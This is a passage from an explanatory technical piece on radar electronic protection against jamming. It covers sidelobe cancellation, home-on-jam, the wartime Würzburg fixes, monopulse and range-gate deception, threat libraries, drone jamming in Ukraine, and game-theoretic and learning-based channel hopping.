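Farina puts the practical limit of sidelobe cancellation at about 20 to 30 decibels, although the theoretical limit is much higher. Against a stand-off jammer at a fixed distance, a 20-decibel reduction in jamming power would multiply the burn-through range by about 3.2, and a 30-decibel reduction by about 5.6, if the receiver's own noise remained negligible.

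Differences between the two antennas, their receivers and the paths to them reduce the correlation. If the jamming reached the auxiliary 10 nanoseconds later than the main antenna, a path difference of 3 metres, a single weight could cancel about 29 decibels of evenly spread noise in a receiver 2 megahertz wide, but only about 9 decibels in one 20 megahertz wide. The phase shift caused by the delay changes with frequency, so it varies more across the wider band. Designers therefore place the auxiliaries close to the centre of the main antenna. Spreading pulses over a wide band to weaken a spot jammer makes cancellation harder, unless the radar divides the band into narrower slices and cancels the noise in each separately.

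### Several jammers and adaptive arrays

A canceller also needs at least one auxiliary for each jammer. Suppose two independent noise jammers reach the auxiliary with the same strength and phase, but the main antenna's sidelobes have opposite phases in the two directions. Cancelling one jammer requires a weight of 0.63, and cancelling the other requires −0.63. Their contributions to the average E(m a*) cancel out, so the best single weight is zero and the canceller removes nothing. A second auxiliary that receives the jammers with a different relative phase provides another adjustable weight, so the radar can remove both.

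With several auxiliaries, the radar calculates the weights from two sets of correlations. M contains the correlations among the auxiliary signals, and R contains those between the auxiliaries and the main channel. The best set of weights W is then

W = μ M⁻¹ R,

where μ is a constant. The radar can compute this directly or use a feedback loop that keeps adjusting the weights until the output power stops falling. According to Farina, feedback is cheaper and tolerates less accurate components, but it has to adapt slowly to remain stable. Direct calculation reacts faster, but it needs accurate digital hardware.

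If the canceller adapts so fast that its weights change substantially within one pulse, it may start removing the target's echo. Strong echoes from the ground can also distort the correlations, so that the radar reduces its sensitivity towards the terrain instead of towards the jammer.

Yan and colleagues avoid the problem with ground echoes by listening before the radar transmits, when the receiver picks up its own noise and any active noise jammers but no echoes. The method estimates the jamming from these samples, then uses ordinary radar returns to estimate the ground echoes. It works with frequency agility because the radar can listen on its next frequency before using it. But it assumes that the jammer is already transmitting, so it would miss a jammer that waits for each pulse before sending noise.

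An adaptive array extends cancellation from a few auxiliaries to the whole antenna. It gives each element, or group of elements, an adjustable weight and combines their signals to preserve the echo while placing nulls (directions of almost no sensitivity) towards the jammers. The formula for the best weights is similar, but M covers all the elements and R is replaced by the pattern expected from a target in the chosen direction. In 1990, Farina reported that experimental systems had only about ten adaptive channels because the calculations were demanding. Yan and colleagues write that modern radars apply weights to digital samples from each channel of an electronically steered array.

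The array still has a limited number of weights and needs time to estimate them, so an opponent can add more jammers than the array can cancel or switch them on and off faster than the radar adapts. Cancellation is generic with respect to the content of the noise, but how well it protects the radar depends on how many directions the jamming comes from and how steady it is.

Blanking and cancellation are also vulnerable to cross-polarised jamming, in which the radio waves oscillate at right angles to those the antenna was designed for. Antennas usually respond much less to such waves, but if that response is poorly controlled, the main and auxiliary gains may no longer have the intended relationship. Farina warns that both techniques can then become ineffective. He recommends keeping the response to the wrong polarisation at least 25 decibels below the main beam's peak gain, and applying the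 same care to the auxiliaries.

### Combining the two

A radar may use both a canceller, which suits steady noise, and a blanker, which suits short pulses. The canceller first removes the noise, which would otherwise make the blanker block the receiver's output continuously, and the blanker then rejects false targets. The combination helps when a stand-off jammer hides aircraft with noise while another transmitter sends false echoes.

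A canceller followed by a blanker is not necessarily the best arrangement. *Adaptive Detection of Coherent Radar Targets in the Presence of Noise Jamming* cites earlier work in which a detector with a data-dependent threshold outperformed that cascade. The paper also describes the adaptive sidelobe blanker, which declares a target only if the received signal passes two tests. The first looks for a structured signal in the noise, and the second checks whether that signal came from the main beam.

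Yan and colleagues try to avoid blanking. Their method assumes that only a few directions contain a target or a deception jammer, and estimates those directions and the strength of each signal. It can recognise a false echo in the same range bin as a real one without discarding both. That would remove an important weakness of the blanker, but the supporting results come from simulations.

### Jamming through the main beam

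Neither blanking nor cancellation removes jamming that arrives through the main beam from the target's direction. In the blanking example, a false echo from a jammer on the target is 21 decibels stronger in the main channel, just as the real echo is, so the gate stays open and both pass through.

A canceller would have to amplify the auxiliary's signal by 21 decibels to match the jamming, which would also multiply the auxiliary receiver's noise power by about 126. Even without that noise, any weight that removed the jamming would also remove the real echo, because both arrive from the same direction and have the same ratio of strengths in the two channels.

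An aircraft that carries its own jammer is therefore protected whenever the main beam points at it. The radar may still suppress the jammer when the beam points elsewhere, which helps it detect other aircraft. Masters describes main-lobe blanking, in which the radar switches off its receiver whenever the beam passes over a jammer. This keeps the jamming off the display but leaves a blind sector around the aircraft that the operator most wants to see.

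A narrower main beam makes the blind sector smaller. An adaptive array can also measure a jammer's direction more precisely than an ordinary beam of the same size, because its nulls are sharper than its beams. Farina estimated in 1990 that hardware could distinguish two unrelated noise sources a quarter of a beamwidth apart. The radar still cannot recover the echo of an aircraft exactly in line with its jammer, but it can use the jamming signal's direction to attack the jammer.

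### Home-on-jam

A home-on-jam missile uses a receiver to measure the direction of a jamming signal and steers towards the jammer. Missiles that normally rely on their own radar or on satellite navigation can switch to this mode when jamming makes their usual guidance too poor. A more powerful jammer hides an aircraft better from radar, but it also gives the missile a stronger signal to follow.

The missile can home on the jammer without measuring its range. If the direction to the jammer stays constant as the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. The missile therefore turns whenever that direction drifts. If the jammer moves to the right as seen from the missile, the missile turns right until the movement stops.

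The crew launching the missile does need the range, to judge whether the jammer is close enough to hit. A radar that has lost the echo in noise can still track the jammer's bearing, and Masters suggests using two or more radars to triangulate its position. Suppose two radars 20 kilometres apart each measure the bearing of a jammer about 60 kilometres in front of them to within half a degree. The error in range is then typically about 2 kilometres. That may be accurate enough to decide whether to launch, and the missile can correct its own course afterwards.

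Triangulation becomes harder with several jammers. If two radars each measure bearings to three jammers, the bearing lines cross at up to nine points, only three of which are jammer positions. A third radar can rule out most of the false crossings, as long as jamming doesn't stop the radars from exchanging data.

Home-on-jam weapons exist for several kinds of jammer. The US AGM-88 HARM is an anti-radiation missile, designed to home in on enemy radars, and later modifications allow it to attack jammers as well. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a US guided bomb that normally uses satellite navigation, and its extended-range version can also have a home-on-jam feature for attacking satellite navigation jammers on the ground.

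Masters classifies home-on-jam missiles as electronic protection when they attack jammers. They may also deter opponents from jamming at all. Unlike blanking and cancellation, home-on-jam is most useful against an aircraft carrying its own jammer, because the source of the signal is also the target. It works against many waveforms, but only if the missile's receiver covers the jammer's frequencies and the jammer transmits long enough for the missile to follow it.

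### Answers to home-on-jam

The simplest counter to home-on-jam is to switch the jammer off. The missile loses the signal it was following, but the radar recovers the aircraft's echo and can resume normal tracking. A missile with its own radar can go back to using it, or continue for a while on the last measured course. Switching off works best if the aircraft also turns, since the missile may otherwise predict its position. It helps even less against a satellite-guided bomb, because the bomb can then receive the satellite signals again and a jammer fixed to the ground cannot move out of the way.

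Two aircraft can instead take turns jamming, a technique called blinking, so that the apparent source jumps between them. Farina gives a typical switching rate of 0.1 to 10 times a second and notes that blinking can confuse both missiles that home in on jamming and radars tracking the aircraft's direction. Masters adds that a radar using range and velocity gates is affected only if both aircraft are within the same gates. A missile that follows direction alone doesn't have these gates to protect it.

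Suppose the two aircraft are 300 metres apart, and a missile approaching at 1 kilometre per second steers towards their midpoint. If its receiver can separate them once they appear 10 degrees apart from the missile's position, it does so about 1.7 kilometres away. The missile then has 1.7 seconds to move 150 metres sideways, which takes a steady acceleration of about 10 times gravity. A highly manoeuvrable missile could still hit one of them, but a less agile one would pass between them. Whether blinking works therefore depends on the missile's hardware as well as on the timing and spacing of the jammers.

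An opponent can also move the jammer off the crewed aircraft by dropping expendable jammers, towing decoys, or sending uncrewed aircraft ahead with jammers on board. Farina notes that a jammer operating between the attackers and the radar spends considerable time within range of enemy weapons, so only relatively cheap remotely piloted aircraft may be practical for this. If a missile hits one of them, the defender has used an expensive missile and the crewed aircraft is still intact.

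A decoy is less able to hide an aircraft when it is too far away to jam the radar through the main beam. A main beam one degree wide covers about 870 metres at a range of 50 kilometres, so a decoy towed 100 metres behind an aircraft can both jam the radar through the main beam and draw the missile away. An uncrewed jammer several kilometres to the side is safer for the crewed aircraft, but its signal enters through the sidelobes when the radar points at that aircraft. The radar can then use a blanker against the jammer's false pulses or a canceller against its noise.

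## What does a fix for one jammer look like, and how long does it last?

A fix for one jammer usually relies on a difference between the jammer's signal and a real echo, or denies the jammer information it needs. The fix lasts until the opponent removes that difference or gets the information another way. German engineers went through this cycle several times in less than two years with the Würzburg, the radar that aimed most of their anti-aircraft guns.

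### The Würzburg fixes

The Würzburg was a mobile German radar that worked at about 560 megahertz. Germany built 3,000 to 4,000 of the most common model, according to Price's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (1985), which is based on wartime records and interviews. On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of thin metal strips, which the British called Window and Americans called chaff. The strips were about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so they resonated with the radio wave and reflected it strongly. A bundle weighing less than two ounces returned as strong an echo as a bomber, according to *Electronics Warfare* (1945), an official US account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy.

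Germany had investigated chaff in 1940 and found it so effective that the authorities stopped the work and kept it secret, in case the Allies learned of it. After British paratroops captured a Würzburg radar in February 1942, the Luftwaffe expected electronic jamming and ordered a modification that would let the radar change frequency, but this did little against chaff.

The main fix for chaff, Würzlaus, used the Doppler effect. A small oscillator controlled the phase of the transmitted pulses so the receiver could compare one echo with the next. At the Würzburg's wavelength, an aircraft approaching at 100 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 370 hertz. Chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind, so its echo stayed nearly steady on the screen while the aircraft's fluctuated. Under ideal conditions, an operator could track an aircraft whose echo had a third of the chaff's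 amplitude.

Conditions were often worse than that. A wind of 20 metres per second blowing towards the radar gives the chaff a Doppler shift of about 75 hertz, which makes it look less stationary. An aircraft flying across the radar's line of sight has almost no Doppler shift. Operators also needed considerable skill to keep the device in tune.

Price's thesis reproduces a US intelligence report from June 1945 that credits two German engineers with inventing Würzlaus within two weeks of the Hamburg raid. However, a German wartime chronology summarised in *Düppel considerations* shows that on 6 January 1943 a test station had already recommended investigating a Doppler method. Engineers were able to demonstrate Würzlaus on 10 August, just over two weeks after the raid, partly because the idea already existed.

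Two more devices followed. Taunus filtered out slowly changing parts of the signal to clear some of the chaff from the screen. Nürnberg let the operator listen for the flicker that propellers add to an aircraft's echo. A three-bladed propeller turning 20 times a second produces a flicker of 60 hertz. Nürnberg was too imprecise for aiming guns, but it helped operators roughly follow an aircraft through dense chaff until a gap let them use Würzlaus again.

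Within three months of the first raid, 60 per cent of Würzburgs had the three devices. The Luftwaffe made training films and flew practice raids with chaff, but most operators had to learn in the field, and from late 1943 the flak units were losing experienced men to the draft. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a transcription of articles from a wartime US radar magazine, adds that all three devices shortened the radar's range. Allied analysts therefore thought them ineffective until prisoners captured in Normandy reported that German crews valued them.

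Würzlaus raised M, the burn-through formula's term for the jamming that the radar could tolerate, but only for chaff. If an operator had previously needed the aircraft's echo to be as strong as the chaff's, tracking it at a third of the chaff's amplitude means tolerating nine times the power, so M rises from 1 to 9. The power reflected by a cloud of strips grows roughly in proportion to their number, so the bombers would need about nine times as much chaff to restore the earlier effect. The US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from England, dropped 40 tons in February 1944 and almost exactly nine times as much, 355 tons, in May, but its raids were also getting bigger, so the chaff around each formation did not become nine times as dense.

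### Chaff and noise together

American bombers began using Carpet, a noise jammer tuned to the Würzburg's frequencies, in October 1943, and added chaff in December. The Luftwaffe answered Carpet with Wismar, the frequency-changing modification it had ordered earlier. Wismar added a second band, 517 to 529 megahertz, to the original 553 to 566. A practised crew could retune within a band in less than a minute, but switching bands took about four minutes and required a mechanic.

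Each Carpet covered only 2 to 3 megahertz. In autumn 1943, a formation of 20 aircraft could cover the whole original band by setting each jammer to a slightly different frequency. The second band and a change to smaller formations made this much harder. The Luftwaffe had modified a large share of its radars by March 1944, and in May the first American bombers with manually tuned Carpets began jamming the new band. But deliveries were slow, and fewer than one in ten of the Eighth Air Force's heavy bombers carried any Carpet at the end of May, so the fix stayed useful for longer.

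With manual tuning, an operator on board found the radars tracking the formation and set the jammers to match. The US magazine reports that one bomb group lost 2.55 per cent of its aircraft to anti-aircraft fire in July 1944, when it used chaff and pre-tuned jammers, and 0.4 per cent in August, after it changed to manual tuning. The transcriber doubts the comparison because Germany's situation was changing so quickly. Two months of data from one group are also too little to show that manual tuning caused the drop.

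Wismar and Würzlaus also interfered with each other. After a crew changed frequency to escape Carpet, they had to readjust Würzlaus carefully, which took considerable time and left the radar exposed to chaff. A German flak general, Giese, told interrogators that noise jamming alone would have failed because some radars would soon have found a clear frequency. Chaff could still disrupt those radars while their crews readjusted Würzlaus.

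German engineers developed Tastlaus, which worked alongside frequency changes and had replaced Würzlaus on most radars by early 1945. Another device, K-Laus, could supposedly track aircraft through chaff echoes with 15 to 20 times the amplitude of the aircraft's own, but only about 125 radars received it before the war ended.

The intelligence report estimates that from late 1944, chaff and noise together reduced radar-directed anti-aircraft fire to about a quarter of its normal effectiveness. One general said that the guns around Berlin needed about 800 shells to bring down an aircraft in favourable conditions and about 3,000 in unfavourable ones. These figures are rough. Fifteen Würzburg operators estimated how often they could track through combined jamming, and their answers ranged from never to 80 per cent of the time, with an average of 30 per cent. The laboratory that wrote the report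 had also helped to develop the jamming equipment. But the interviews suggest that the fixes worked for a while. General Veith, who ran the flak artillery schools, said that crews had partly overcome chaff and that jamming became really serious only after October 1944, more than a year after Hamburg.

The fixes also occupied many engineers. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy counts 13 anti-jamming devices in service and 19 more under development, and estimates that, on average, half of Germany's ultra-high-frequency engineers, about 4,000 people, were working on them. Price calls this account mainly self-congratulatory, but he agrees that crash programmes to modify or replace existing radars delayed the real solution, a new family of radars at much higher frequencies. Germany had captured a British radar of that kind early in 1943, which worked at 3,300 megahertz. Its own first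 microwave system for anti-aircraft guns began operational tests only around the start of 1945, and no second one entered service.

When German noise and chaff disrupted American SCR-268 gun radars at Anzio, Italy, early in 1944, engineers hastily added noise limiters and narrowed the receivers' bandwidth. Soon afterwards, 20 replacement microwave radars arrived, which worked at frequencies that the German jammers and chaff didn't affect. The new radars were a broader fix than the modifications, although another jammer could still have been built for their frequencies.

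A specialised jammer can become obsolete just as a specialised fix can. Tuba, an American ground transmitter weighing more than 170 tons, was meant to jam the 490-megahertz radar in German night fighters. By the time it was ready in 1944, the Luftwaffe had responded to chaff by largely replacing that radar with one that worked at about 90 megahertz. The new radar went undetected for several months because its frequencies were close to those of German early-warning stations.

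### From conical scanning to monopulse

The most common Würzburg model measured direction by conical scanning, a method that later tracking radars automated. The beam points slightly off the antenna's axis and rotates around it. A target on the axis returns an echo of constant strength, while the echo from a target off the axis grows and fades once per rotation. The timing of the peak shows which way the antenna should move.

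A jammer on the target aircraft can reverse this signal. The radar's pulses also grow and fade as they reach the aircraft, so the jammer can measure the rotation and send back its strongest copies when the incoming pulses are weakest. Engineers call this inverse-gain jamming.

Suppose the echo reaches the receiver with amplitude 1 + 0.2 cos θ, where θ is the beam's position in its rotation, and the jammer's signal arrives with amplitude 2 − 0.8 cos θ. If the two add in phase, the radar receives 3 − 0.6 cos θ. The variation has changed sign, so the antenna turns away from the aircraft.

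Radar designers responded by keeping the transmitting beam still and rotating only the receiving beam. The aircraft then receives steady pulses, so its jammer can't detect the timing of the rotation. But the radar still compares echoes received at different moments, and a jammer can interfere with that comparison by guessing the timing.

Suppose the jammer's operator knows only that the scan rate lies between 20 and 60 turns a second. The jammer can vary its power at 20 hertz and raise that frequency by 1 hertz every second. If the antenna responds to variations within 1 hertz of the true scan rate, the jamming disturbs it for about two seconds in every 40. That may be enough to break the track at a critical moment, and an operator who learns the scan rate from intelligence can concentrate the jamming there. Scanning only on receive was therefore closer to a patch, because it blocked one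 source of information and left the measurement unchanged.

Monopulse changes the measurement. A monopulse radar receives each echo through several beams at once and compares them immediately, so it can measure direction from a single pulse. If two beams pointing slightly left and right receive amplitudes of 1.1 and 0.9, the radar divides their difference by their sum:

(1.1 − 0.9) / (1.1 + 0.9) = 0.1.

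If a jammer on the target doubles the signal, the beams receive 2.2 and 1.8, and the result is still 0.1. The jammer can no longer move the antenna by varying its power from pulse to pulse, whatever pattern it uses. A strong jamming signal may even help the radar, which can track the signal's direction accurately.

Monopulse counts as a broad redesign because it defeats all deceptions that vary the strength of a signal from a single point. Designers also had another reason to adopt it, unrelated to jamming. An aircraft's echo flickers naturally as the aircraft turns, and that flicker can produce false direction errors in conical scanning. The main drawback of monopulse is that it needs extra receiver channels, which have to stay closely matched.

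The comparison between beams still assumes that the signal comes from one point and has the expected polarisation. Cross-eye jamming attacks the assumption about the point. The aircraft carries two repeaters as far apart as possible, for example on its wingtips, and they send copies of the radar's pulse that arrive almost exactly out of phase. The combined wave reaches the radar tilted, as if it came from somewhere beside the aircraft. If the repeaters are a distance d apart, a is the ratio of their amplitudes and φ is the phase difference at the radar, the apparent source lies approximately

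(d/2) × (1 − a²) / (1 + a² + 2a cos φ)

from the midpoint between them.

With repeaters 10 metres apart, an amplitude ratio of 0.9 and a phase difference of 180 degrees, the apparent source is 95 metres from the aircraft's centre. A phase error of only 10 degrees reduces this to about 25 metres. The signals also nearly cancel at 180 degrees, leaving one hundredth of the power the stronger repeater would deliver alone. The aircraft therefore needs transmitters that are both very precise and powerful, or its ordinary echo will dominate.

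Cross-polarised jamming exploits the antenna's different pattern for waves that oscillate at right angles to those it is designed to receive. In that pattern, the comparison between beams can give a false direction, or even reverse it. This jamming can also upset sidelobe blankers and cancellers. The jammer has to overcome the antenna's weak response to such waves. If that response is 25 decibels below the normal one, as Farina recommended, the jammer also has to set its polarisation to within about 3 degrees. With a larger error, the normally polarised part of its signal is stronger at the receiver than the cross-polarised part and helps the radar find the aircraft.

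Monopulse made the cheap methods of angle deception useless, though opponents could still use expensive ones. Patches to conical scanning had achieved much less, because a jammer could counter them by changing how it varied its power.

### Range-gate pull-off and the leading edge

Range-gate pull-off exploits the way a radar's range gate follows an echo. The jammer sends increasingly delayed copies of the radar's pulse to draw the gate away from the real echo. A typical tracker divides the gate into an early half and a late half, compares the energy in each, and moves the gate later if the late half has more. A strong copy that overlaps the end of the echo therefore pulls the gate later, even before the two signals separate.

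A leading-edge tracker follows the start of the combined signal instead. Unless the jammer predicts the pulse, it has to receive the pulse before copying it, so the copy begins after the echo. If the copy is delayed by 100 nanoseconds, equivalent to 15 metres of range, the first 100 nanoseconds of the signal contain only the echo. A tracker that uses only the first 50 nanoseconds stays with the aircraft, however strong the copy becomes later.

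Leading-edge tracking reduces the radar's sensitivity. In a plain pulse lasting one microsecond, the first 50 nanoseconds contain only a twentieth of the energy, a loss of 13 decibels. The receiver also needs a bandwidth of about 20 megahertz to resolve such a short interval, while 1 megahertz is roughly enough for the whole pulse. The wider bandwidth lets in more noise, so designers may use leading-edge tracking only when they suspect pull-off.

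The fix's remaining weakness is its assumption that the real echo arrives first. Range-gate pull-in defeats it whenever the jammer can predict the next pulse, because the false target can then arrive before the real echo and supply the leading edge that the radar tracks. A jammer can also cover the start of the real echo with noise, or shorten the false echo's delay until the radar can't separate the leading edges of the two echoes. If the radar transmits a chirp, a frequency-shifted copy can appear ahead of the real echo after pulse compression.

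Leading-edge tracking is narrower than monopulse because it defeats pull-off in only one direction, and only under one timing condition. But many jammers meet that condition, including ones the designer has never seen, partly because a transmitter cannot copy a pulse before receiving it. A patch can remain useful for decades if it relies on a limit like this and the radar uses it alongside other patches.

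### Threat libraries and reprogramming

Armed forces now organise much of this work in advance. Receivers on aircraft, ships and satellites collect an opponent's signals, and analysts turn the recordings into a threat library, a database of signal features such as frequency, pulse width and repetition rate. Mission data files adapt the library to a particular aircraft and region, so the aircraft's receivers can identify a signal and its jammer can choose a suitable response. When the opponent changes its equipment, engineers revise and test the files before sending them to the units.

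The Eighth Air Force already had a simple version of this in 1944. Receivers on some bombers measured the frequencies of the Würzburg radars. Each week, headquarters sent every heavy bomber unit an updated chart, which ground crews used to set the Carpet jammers.

A modern update can take longer because it changes much more than a few transmitter settings. In the late 2010s, the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the laboratory preparing mission data for the F-35 fighter needed months to create, test and verify a new file because its tools were so cumbersome. Much of that time goes into preventing mistakes, since a wrong entry could make an aircraft ignore a real threat or misidentify a friendly radar.

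Opponents can also keep settings out of the library by not using them in peacetime. Engineers call these settings war reserve modes. The 90-megahertz German night-fighter radar had similar protection because Allied analysts failed to distinguish it from familiar stations.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme in 2012 to shorten this cycle for jammers. It aimed to develop aircraft software that could isolate an unfamiliar radar signal, devise a countermeasure during the mission and judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure had worked. That judgement is difficult because the radar's display is not visible from the aircraft. The radar may change mode for some reason unrelated to the jamming, or keep transmitting normally even when the jamming is working.

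*Intelligent electronic countermeasures (ECM) against modern radar systems*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FHR, describes a similar plan. The institute expects radars to change faster and faster, so countermeasures will have to adapt about as quickly. It proposes reconfigurable hardware and a threat library that learns from feedback on each countermeasure. Radar designers could use the same methods to speed up their fixes. Faster updates may therefore make each fix useful for less time without giving either side a lasting lead.

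### Update times in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine suggests how short the cycle can be when both sides use the same equipment every day. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the figure was 6 per cent. Patt estimated that a new weapon had about two weeks at its peak before countermeasures appeared. His figures come from testimony rather than a controlled trial, and Excalibur faced jammers that were already numerous.

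Small drones depend on radio links for control and video, and on satellite navigation. When jamming blocks a link, engineers can move it to another frequency or change its software, and the opponent then has to find the new signal and build or retune a jammer. Drone units and manufacturers often say this cycle takes weeks or a few months, but their accounts are anecdotal and vary along the front. A software change can reach many drones quickly if their radios support the new frequency. Otherwise, someone has to replace the radio or its antenna.

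Both armies also use drones controlled through a long optical fibre that unwinds in flight. These drones have no radio control link to jam, whatever frequency or waveform the opponent chooses. This protects control of the drone much more broadly than another change of frequency would, but the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

Adaptive arrays can give satellite-navigation receivers broader protection, but an array with N elements can cancel at most N − 1 independent jammers in different directions. Russian attack drones of the Iranian-designed Shahed type carried four-element arrays early in the war, then eight-element ones, and by 2025 some had sixteen elements. Their theoretical limit rose from three jammers to seven and then fifteen, but the practical limit is lower when jammers are close together or the channels are poorly matched.

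Adding antenna elements costs more than changing software because every drone needs new hardware. Satellite-navigation signals have a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, and elements are usually about half a wavelength apart, so a square array of sixteen is nearly 30 centimetres wide, measured between the centres of its outer elements. The opponent also has to spend more, because overloading the array takes additional transmitters rather than a different waveform from the same jammer. The transmitters must be spread out so that the drone receives their signals from different directions.

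## When is breadth worth more than the best answer to a known jammer?

Breadth is worth more when the jammer is likely to change before the radar can respond. A simple game shows how likely that has to be.

### The channel-hopping game

In an exercise from USAFA ECE's *Electromagnetic Protect*, a lesson for engineering students at the US Air Force Academy, a radar hops among 20 channels and a jammer covers four of them. If the radar picks a channel at random for each pulse, 80 per cent of its pulses avoid the jamming on average, whichever four channels the jammer covers.

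Suppose the radar's crew know that one channel is clear and stay on it. Every pulse gets through if the jammer stays where it is, but none does if the jammer detects the channel in use and moves to it. If the jammer stays with probability q, the fixed channel gets 100q per cent of pulses through on average. It beats random hopping only if q is above 0.8.

Staying on the clear channel is a best response, the choice that does best against one known opponent strategy. Random hopping is a minimax strategy, the choice with the best worst-case result across all opponent strategies. No strategy can guarantee the radar more than 80 per cent unjammed pulses on average, because the jammer can pick its four channels at random for each pulse and hit one pulse in five on average, whichever channels the radar chooses.

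The crew can also combine the two approaches by hopping at random among the 16 clear channels. If the jammer stays put, 100 per cent get through. If it moves its four channels into that group, 12 of the 16 remain clear and 75 per cent get through. Hopping among the clear channels therefore beats hopping over all 20 whenever q is above 0.2. Most of the risk in using a fixed channel came from giving up randomness, and only a little from relying on knowledge of the jammer.

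Over many pulses, the crew can also change a fixed channel after the jammer finds it. Suppose the jammer finds the radar's channel once every 100 pulses. If the radar detects the jamming and changes channel within 20 pulses, it loses fewer than 20 in every 100 and does better than random hopping. Software that retunes in milliseconds may be fast enough, but a threat library that takes months to update is too slow.

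Minimax hopping is uniform only when all the channels are equally good. Suppose a radar has two channels and a jammer can cover one. When the channels are clear, the radar detects its target 90 per cent of the time on channel A and 60 per cent on channel B, and it detects nothing on a jammed channel. If it splits its pulses equally, the jammer covers A and the radar detects the target 30 per cent of the time. If it uses A for only 40 per cent of pulses, it detects the target 36 per cent of the time whichever channel the jammer covers. The radar has to use its better channel less often because the jammer gains more by covering it.

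### Jammers outside the rules

The 80 per cent guarantee assumes that the jammer has enough power to jam only four channels. USAFA ECE calculates that a jammer spreading its power from one channel to all 20 lowers the jam-to-signal ratio in each by 13 decibels. If the jamming in each channel is still strong enough to hide the echo, hopping doesn't help, and the radar needs some other protection.

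The guarantee also assumes that the jammer learns the radar's channel too late to use it, which isn't true of a fast jammer carried by the target. If the hops follow a repeating code, a slower jammer can record the code and predict the hops. A minimax strategy protects only against the opponent strategies that the game allows, much as a proof of a classifier's robustness covers only the input changes in its threat model.

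The channel game also ignores the drawbacks of transmitting for both sides. *Principal Agent Problem as a Principled Approach to Electronic Counter-Countermeasures in Radar* (Gupta and Krishnamurthy, 2021) models a radar that sets its pulse power according to a noisy measurement of the jamming. The jammer then chooses the power level whose benefit most exceeds the drawbacks. Under certain conditions on the measurement, the radar's best policy is to transmit more power when it measures more jamming. If the jammer misjudges how accurately the radar measures it, the jamming becomes less effective. But the radar also responds less well if it doesn't know the jammer's estimate of that accuracy, so a good response to an opponent can depend on knowing the opponent's mistakes.

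### Learning the jammer's habits

Much recent research tries to have the radar learn a best response during the engagement. Liu and colleagues simulated a radar that had three frequencies and split each pulse into four subpulses, facing a jammer that never used the third frequency. An algorithm that models the opponent needed about eight pulses before it could keep the echo at least 3 decibels above the combined jamming and noise. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation, needed about 40,000 pulses. At the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second, those are about 8 milliseconds and 40 seconds.

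Two other jammers chose their frequencies from the radar's last two pulses, one by a fixed rule and the other with fixed probabilities. Against the first, the opponent-modelling algorithm needed about 1,200 pulses to find a best response, and the deep Q-network needed about 200,000. Against the second, they needed about 2,200 and 1.2 million. Sending 1.2 million pulses takes 20 minutes, which is too long for most engagements. None of the jammers changed its rule, so the tests measure how fast a radar can find a best response, but not how long that response would last against an opponent that also learns.

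Other studies make similar assumptions. In *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), the jammer switches among three types of jamming in sequence, back and forth, or at random, regardless of the radar's response. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a jammer on a communications link is more than 50% likely to stay on a channel where it has just jammed a transmission. That assumption alone would not justify a fixed channel in the 20-channel game, and a jammer that keeps missing has more reason to move.

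In *Adaptive ECCM for Mitigating Smart Jammers* (Pattanayak, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a radar inferred a jammer's goals from its behaviour over 50 simulated interactions. The jammer's payoff fell as the radar's estimate improved. However, the jammer had fixed goals and did not try to mislead the radar. A more cautious opponent could act predictably while the radar was learning, then change its behaviour.

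Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, also studied a communications link, testing it against both fixed jamming patterns and a jammer that learns. With ten channels and fixed patterns, pseudo-random hopping kept about 65 per cent of the link's throughput, a standard learning method kept 97 per cent, and their own method kept nearly 100. They then combined a sweeping jammer with a learning one that could cover three neighbouring channels. Their method kept about 95 per cent of throughput when the learning jammer's policy was fixed, but only 70 per cent when the jammer updated its policy as often as the user did.

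Even at 70 per cent, the method outperformed a strategy trained to approach the Nash equilibrium, in which each side plays a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium play is also minimax play. An adaptive method can beat it only because the simulated jammer makes mistakes, so the extra throughput could disappear against a better jammer.

Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar*, compared a deep Q-network with an equilibrium-seeking algorithm developed for poker. Their radar had three frequencies and sent four pulses, each with three subpulses. In the full game, the jammer could jam one frequency, cover the whole band, or copy the frequency of the first subpulse, which gave about 330 million possible sequences of play. When the jammer could use only two frequencies, the deep Q-network detected the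 target with probability 0.956 and the poker algorithm with 0.938. When the jammer could only copy the first subpulse, the deep Q-network reached 0.887 and the poker algorithm 0.961, so learning against a single known opponent doesn't always find the best response to it.

Li and colleagues also trained jammers against radars with fixed frequency strategies. The jammer tended to copy the radar when it used one frequency throughout each pulse, but tended to cover the whole band when the radar never repeated a frequency within a pulse. The radar's protection therefore affected which jamming technique it faced.

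A radar can adapt without giving up all of the minimax guarantee. Liu and colleagues analyse an algorithm that gradually favours the choices that would have worked best so far, while still choosing at random. For N pulses and K choices, and with exact measurements, its average result falls short of the best single choice in hindsight by at most

2√(ln K / N).

In the 20-channel game, at least one channel was clear for 80 per cent of the pulses, because the jammer covers only a fifth of the channels at a time. After 10,000 pulses, the shortfall is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the algorithm gets at least 76.5 per cent through on average against any jammer the game allows, and at least 96.5 per cent against one that never moves. After 1,000 pulses, the guarantees are only 69 and 89 per cent. Plain random hopping has the better guarantee in a short engagement against an unknown jammer, while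 adaptation can gain more in a long one. To adapt, the radar must also be able to tell after each pulse which channels the jammer covered.

### Measuring a protection

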